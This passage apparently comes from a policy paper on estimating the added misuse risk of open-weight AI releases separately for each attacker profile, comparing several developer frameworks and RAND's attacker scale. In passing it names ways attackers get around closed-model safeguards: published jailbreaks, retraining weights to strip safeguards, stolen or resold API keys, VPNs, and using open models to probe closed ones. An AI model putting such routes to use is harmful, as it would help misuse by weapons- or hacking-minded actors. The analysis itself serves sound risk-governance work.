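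The results would convert easily into effective access. If testers obtained answers to 60 of 100 requests within 200 hours, q would be about 0.6 for an attacker with similar skills who was willing to spend that long. Clymer and colleagues designed the method for novice attackers with less than $30,000, so for a state agency it would give only a lower limit on q. They call the accompanying risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

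*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists figures that an outside auditor would need, including how often identity checks accept false customers, how often jailbreaks work and how often attackers take over accounts. It warns that some of these figures may not be publicly available.

Data on attempts and harm are better for ordinary crime than for espionage, because victims report some fraud and ransomware to police and insurers. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024. The global estimate of $500 billion a year is much less certain, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also leaves out theft of intellectual property, a main aim of many state hacking groups. An analyst who used it to weight successful attacks by harm would therefore underestimate the harm from some of the actors whom closed-model providers try hardest to exclude.

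An analyst can set an upper limit on part of the marginal risk without knowing q. Effective access cannot fall below zero, so the added chance of success per attempt cannot exceed s_new − s_old, provided that the attacker does not combine models. If tests show that a new release raises the chance of success by 0.02 over the model a group already uses, then 50 attempts a year would yield at most one more success on average, however well the bans on closed models work. This limit does not include successes from any extra attempts that the release encourages.

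## Should release decisions use separate estimates for each attacker?

A developer's decision to release a model's weights applies to everyone who can download them, but the added harm can differ greatly between kinds of attacker. The developer could therefore estimate the harm separately for each kind before deciding. It would have to specify which attackers it is considering and which models they can already use, which current safety policies rarely do.

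### How developers describe attackers

Many AI companies publish a safety policy, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published one by April 21, 2026, and collected every phrase describing an attacker who might use AI for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

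Few of the phrases are specific enough to design a test around. The start-up Magic describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing, and testers could copy those conditions. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta's "high-skilled actors" leave open how much money or training an attacker has. These details affect test results. For example, a tester has to decide whether a model gets five attempts at a task or a hundred, based on the imagined attacker's time and money. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field.

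Most of the detail comes from companies that make closed models. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have disclosed little of this kind of information, although they cannot withdraw a model or watch how attackers use it.

None of the collected phrases mentions whether the attacker can use closed models. OpenAI's policy refers to "the level of expected access", but that means access to the model under test. Beyond company policies, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that open releases should be judged against "existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies", but it also did not specify who must be able to use those alternatives.

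Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, comes closer than most to estimating risk separately for each attacker. It separates state from non-state attackers and skilled from unskilled ones. It also covers an outcome only if "that threat actor" could not currently achieve it without general-purpose AI, so the baseline depends on the attacker. But because this baseline excludes general-purpose AI, comparing a model against it measures what such AI adds overall, not what one more release adds. Meta also tests a group of comparable models, including other companies', and promises to publish the results. Those results would supply much of the missing comparison if Meta sorted the models by which attackers can use them.

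### Six attributes and a missing seventh

To remedy the vague terms, Zhang proposes a form with six rows, each with four or five tiers. A profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, from every row.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
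| Organisational capacity | One person or a few, doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources only | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang gives the example of a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has little money, can use a university laboratory and has been planning for months. This person already knows the biology, so testers should focus on whether a model helps with planning. A gang of five hackers might have rented servers and a moderate budget but know little about its targets, so testers should focus on whether a model helps with research. A policy that called both attackers "moderately capable" would hide this difference in the help they need.

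The example also shows how easy it is to overlook an attacker's access to models. Zhang's code for the researcher's technical skill denotes someone who can run a model on their own equipment, but the written description gives the researcher little experience beyond consumer AI services. A researcher who can run a model can use downloaded weights straight away, while one who knows only consumer services needs a company or an accomplice to run the model for them.

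Zhang places closed models under financial capacity, using the price of consumer access to help mark the lowest tier. This implies that anyone with $20 a month can use Claude, an assumption that regional blocks and bans call into question. Zhang's definition of "operational infrastructure," the physical and digital assets an attacker can use, seems broad enough to include an account. Zhang even separates assets the attacker owns from those an intermediary owns and could take back, which is much like the difference between downloaded weights and an account. Zhang's examples of such infrastructure, however, are things like laboratories, regulated materials, computing clusters and private code.

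Access would also fit badly into the existing rows, because their tiers run from least to most capable and access doesn't rise with capability. But Zhang designed the form so that users can add rows. A seventh row could record the attacker's effective access to closed models as a range, along with the best model the attacker could use instead. Because refusals vary by task, the same attacker might need one entry for phishing and another for writing exploits.

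### Four tiers with one baseline

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026 partly answers Zhang's complaint, since Z.ai is a major open-weight developer. Tse and colleagues sort attackers by what they could do with downloaded weights:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools to retrain or edit a model.
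- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

An open-weight release reaches all four tiers at once. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to judge each open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it.

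The marginal-risk step doesn't use the four tiers. It compares a release with the best closed models, so a professional team without a closed-model account gets the same baseline as an ordinary user with a subscription. Repeating the comparison for each tier would help only a little, because the tiers are based on skill and resources, and each would still include both attackers who can use closed models and attackers who can't.

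### A scale made for theft

Another widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on how well AI companies would have to protect their models from thieves. The scale defines five levels of attack by the attackers' resources.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
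| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates; also insiders |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

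RAND's levels are cumulative, so an attacker at one level can do everything that those below it can, which RAND accepts is a simplification. It is reasonable for burglary but fails for access to closed models, which a hobbyist in Ohio can buy openly and a foreign intelligence agency may have to get by deception. Level 3 also groups crime syndicates with insiders, because defending against either takes a similar investment. They are very different for marginal risk, because a dishonest employee at one of Anthropic's vetted partners may already have access to Mythos 5, while a syndicate does not.

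RAND's report leaves out models that are already public, since nobody needs to steal them. Its scale can still help fill in the access row, because attackers can get a closed model by stealing it. An attacker who stole the weights could use the model without refusals, bans or monitoring, so a weaker open-weight release would add almost nothing to what they could do. Few attackers could steal the weights, and those who could are probably not the ones who most need the help. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by Zhang, states that the low- to medium-resourced actors likely to gain most from AI help with weapons are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat even at level 3.

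Stealing an account is much easier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same five levels to the theft of AI companies' research methods. Experts consulted for the paper thought that some techniques, such as exploiting exposed passwords and keys, were feasible even for amateurs. Exposed keys can also let an attacker use a closed model, so attackers who rank low on RAND's scale may still have access to closed models.

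### What separate estimates would add

Whether comparable models are already available depends on the attacker. If a developer had to complete separate profiles for contractors with resold accounts and for a militant group that avoids other people's computers, it would have to state what each could use instead of the new model. Outsiders could then challenge its answers.

Separate estimates for each attacker could also help in comparing developers. Zhang points out that two companies may appear to measure the same risk but have different attackers in mind, so each is "measuring a delta against a different zero".

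A single average can also hide the attacker responsible for most of the added harm. In the worked example with invented numbers, the militant group accounted for nearly all the added harm. The typical attacker was a paying criminal, so a developer who looked only at that case would have estimated the marginal risk at zero.

Separate estimates would also show which tests are missing. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave added harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, but they compared the model's hacking skills only with o3's. A table with a row for hackers without access to o3 would have had an empty cell, and someone would have had to decide whether to run the missing test.

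### Objections and replies

A single release decision can rest on separate estimates for each attacker, even though a developer cannot release weights to some people and withhold them from others. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that such terms are often hard to enforce. Similarly, a city cannot choose who drinks the water it treats, so it has to check separately that the water is safe for infants.

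Developers can also choose how and when to release a model. For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend options such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Separate estimates for each attacker would help developers judge what such a delay achieves. A hacker barred by American companies might use a Chinese developer's API right away, though the developer could monitor and ban him. A group that trusts no provider would have to wait for the weights.

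Tse and colleagues raise the harder problem that attackers share their work. Anyone can download a copy of the model that a skilled team has stripped of its safeguards, so every attacker profile should assume a model without safeguards. But the profiles' baselines should still differ, because downloading that copy doesn't change which closed-model accounts and older models a person already had. Sharing is therefore a better argument against sorting attackers by skill than against sorting them by access.

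Attackers also get access to closed models through resellers and stolen keys, and investigators often cannot tell who is behind an account. This makes it hard to estimate a named group's access, but developers don't need to, because each profile describes a kind of attacker. A developer can estimate what a release adds for any group that gets help from closed models with, say, 20% to 90% of its tasks. If the evidence does not distinguish two kinds of attacker, both should get the same range, even if the rules exclude only one of them.

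Dividing attackers by access is useful only if some estimates have narrower ranges than others, and there is some evidence that they do. Closed models refuse some tasks far more than others, and a group that needs secrecy may avoid every provider even if it could buy many accounts. Refusals and secrecy are firmer grounds for separate estimates than country lists, because many barred users get round those with a VPN.

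The states that closed-model providers try hardest to exclude may gain the least from an open release. They employ experts, who Zhang observes need only marginal help from AI for complex operations, and China also has strong models of its own. The estimated marginal risk from a Chinese hacking unit may therefore be close to zero. The developer would have to make the estimate to know this, and could not assume the same for a Russian or Iranian unit that depends on foreign models. Even a small rise in a state's chance of success can matter if each success does great damage.

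A developer could also pick whichever attacker makes its release look safe. Zhang proposes a safeguard from medicine and economics, where researchers register their plans before seeing results. Developers would describe the attackers they consider in their safety policies, and the report accompanying each model would explain how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent body would audit both and keep a dated public registry. For marginal risk, developers should register a rule for choosing the baseline, such as using the best open-weight model available on release day, because any model they named in advance would soon be out of date.

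This would restrain only the developers that took part. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. But a single estimate gives developers just as much room to choose which attacker to consider. A developer that compares its model only with the best closed one has in effect picked an attacker with full access to closed models, without ever having to defend that choice.

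Nationality is not evidence of malice. Most people in blocked countries who want a closed model want it for ordinary work, and an estimate that counted them all as potential attackers would be wrong and unfair. Analysts should therefore start each profile with what the attacker wants to do, then consider what the attacker can use.

Like attackers, ordinary people gain the most from open weights when they can't use closed models. Tse and colleagues list benefits such as better defences that people can run on their own computers, models for neglected languages, and access for developing regions. For example, security staff at a hospital in Tehran, whom OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refuse to serve, could use a new open-weight model to check their software. A developer that counts the extra harm from barred attackers should also count these extra benefits.

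### A single worst-case attacker

A simpler method is to consider only the most capable attacker. This works well for measuring what a model can do, because if a skilled, well-funded team cannot get dangerous help from a model, a less capable attacker is unlikely to. Wallace and colleagues took this approach when they retrained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, and Tse and colleagues recommend something similar.

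Assessing only the most capable attacker works less well for marginal risk, because that attacker is often not the one who gains most. A level 5 operation on RAND's scale might already have a stolen or domestic model. The largest added harm might come from a smaller group with destructive aims, no access to closed models and only a weak open-weight model. The developer would have to compare several attackers to find that group, and the method would no longer be simple.

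The choice of worst-case attacker could decide whether a release goes ahead. If the worst case is a state with a good domestic model, a developer might approve a release that greatly helps a militant group. If it is an attacker without access to a closed model, almost any improvement on existing open-weight models adds some risk. The developer would then need to set a limit on how much added risk is acceptable, or it could never publish a better model in that field.

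The main cost is retraining the model for misuse. Zhang puts large-scale work of this kind at $1 million to $10 million. A large developer can afford that for a major release, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies the computing cost of such tests as a particular obstacle to evaluating thousands of models.

### One estimate at three levels of access

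A developer could instead run one set of tests and calculate the added risk three times, for attackers with full, partial and no access to closed models. It would test the new model, a leading closed model and the best existing open-weight model on the same tasks, then change only the attacker's effective access between calculations.

As long as the closed model is at least as good as the attacker's alternative, the added risk cannot fall as access falls. The results therefore fit one of a few patterns:

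| Added risk compared with the developer's limit | What it means for the release |
|---|---|
| Below the limit even with no access | The developer can proceed without settling who has closed models |
| Above the limit only with partial or no access | The decision depends on which attackers lack access and how much harm they could do |
| Above the limit even with full access | The model adds too much for everyone, so the developer should delay it, restrict it or reduce its abilities |

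OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss came close to making separate estimates for each attacker. The model added little for someone with full use of o3, and only a small amount for someone limited to other open-weight models. People could therefore have agreed that the added risk in biology was small even if they disagreed about how many attackers had closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a harder case, because what it adds for hackers depends on whether they already had DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash or only Kimi K3. A developer should therefore state which model it assumes attackers would otherwise use, and should repeat the estimate with a weaker one if some attackers cannot afford to run the best.

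The estimate for full access may be slightly too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes such weaknesses harder to find directly. An open release could then raise effective access to closed models for everyone.

Sorting attackers into three levels of access also leaves out their aims. A militant group and a student who avoids online services for privacy would get the same result. So would two groups whose attacks do very different amounts of damage. When the release decision depends on access, the developer still needs attacker profiles to make it.

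| Method | What it would change in a release decision | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single worst-case attacker | Could stop a release that looks safe for typical attackers, or approve one that helps a different attacker | Expensive retraining, but only one case to assess |
| Three levels of access | Would show whether the decision depends on access at all | Tests of two more models on the same tasks, then simple arithmetic |
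| Separate profiles | Would show which attackers account for the added harm and whether a staged release would delay it | Evidence on access, attempts and harm for each attacker, and sometimes separate tests |

The costs are judgements, since no developer has published what the three methods would cost for the same model. Separate profiles are likely to need the most staff. For the profile of Zhang's graduate researcher, testers would have to recruit people with doctoral training in biology. For the gang of hackers, they would also have to run several working sessions with a group, since neither test could replace the other.

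A developer can do this work in stages. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, and starting with less burdensome tests that may be enough to rule out elevated risk. Here the least burdensome useful test compares the new model with the best existing open-weight one, which shows how much an attacker with no closed model would gain. If even that attacker gains very little, the developer can stop. If the gain is large, the developer can add a closed model to the comparison, then build profiles for the few attackers whose access or potential for harm could change the decision.
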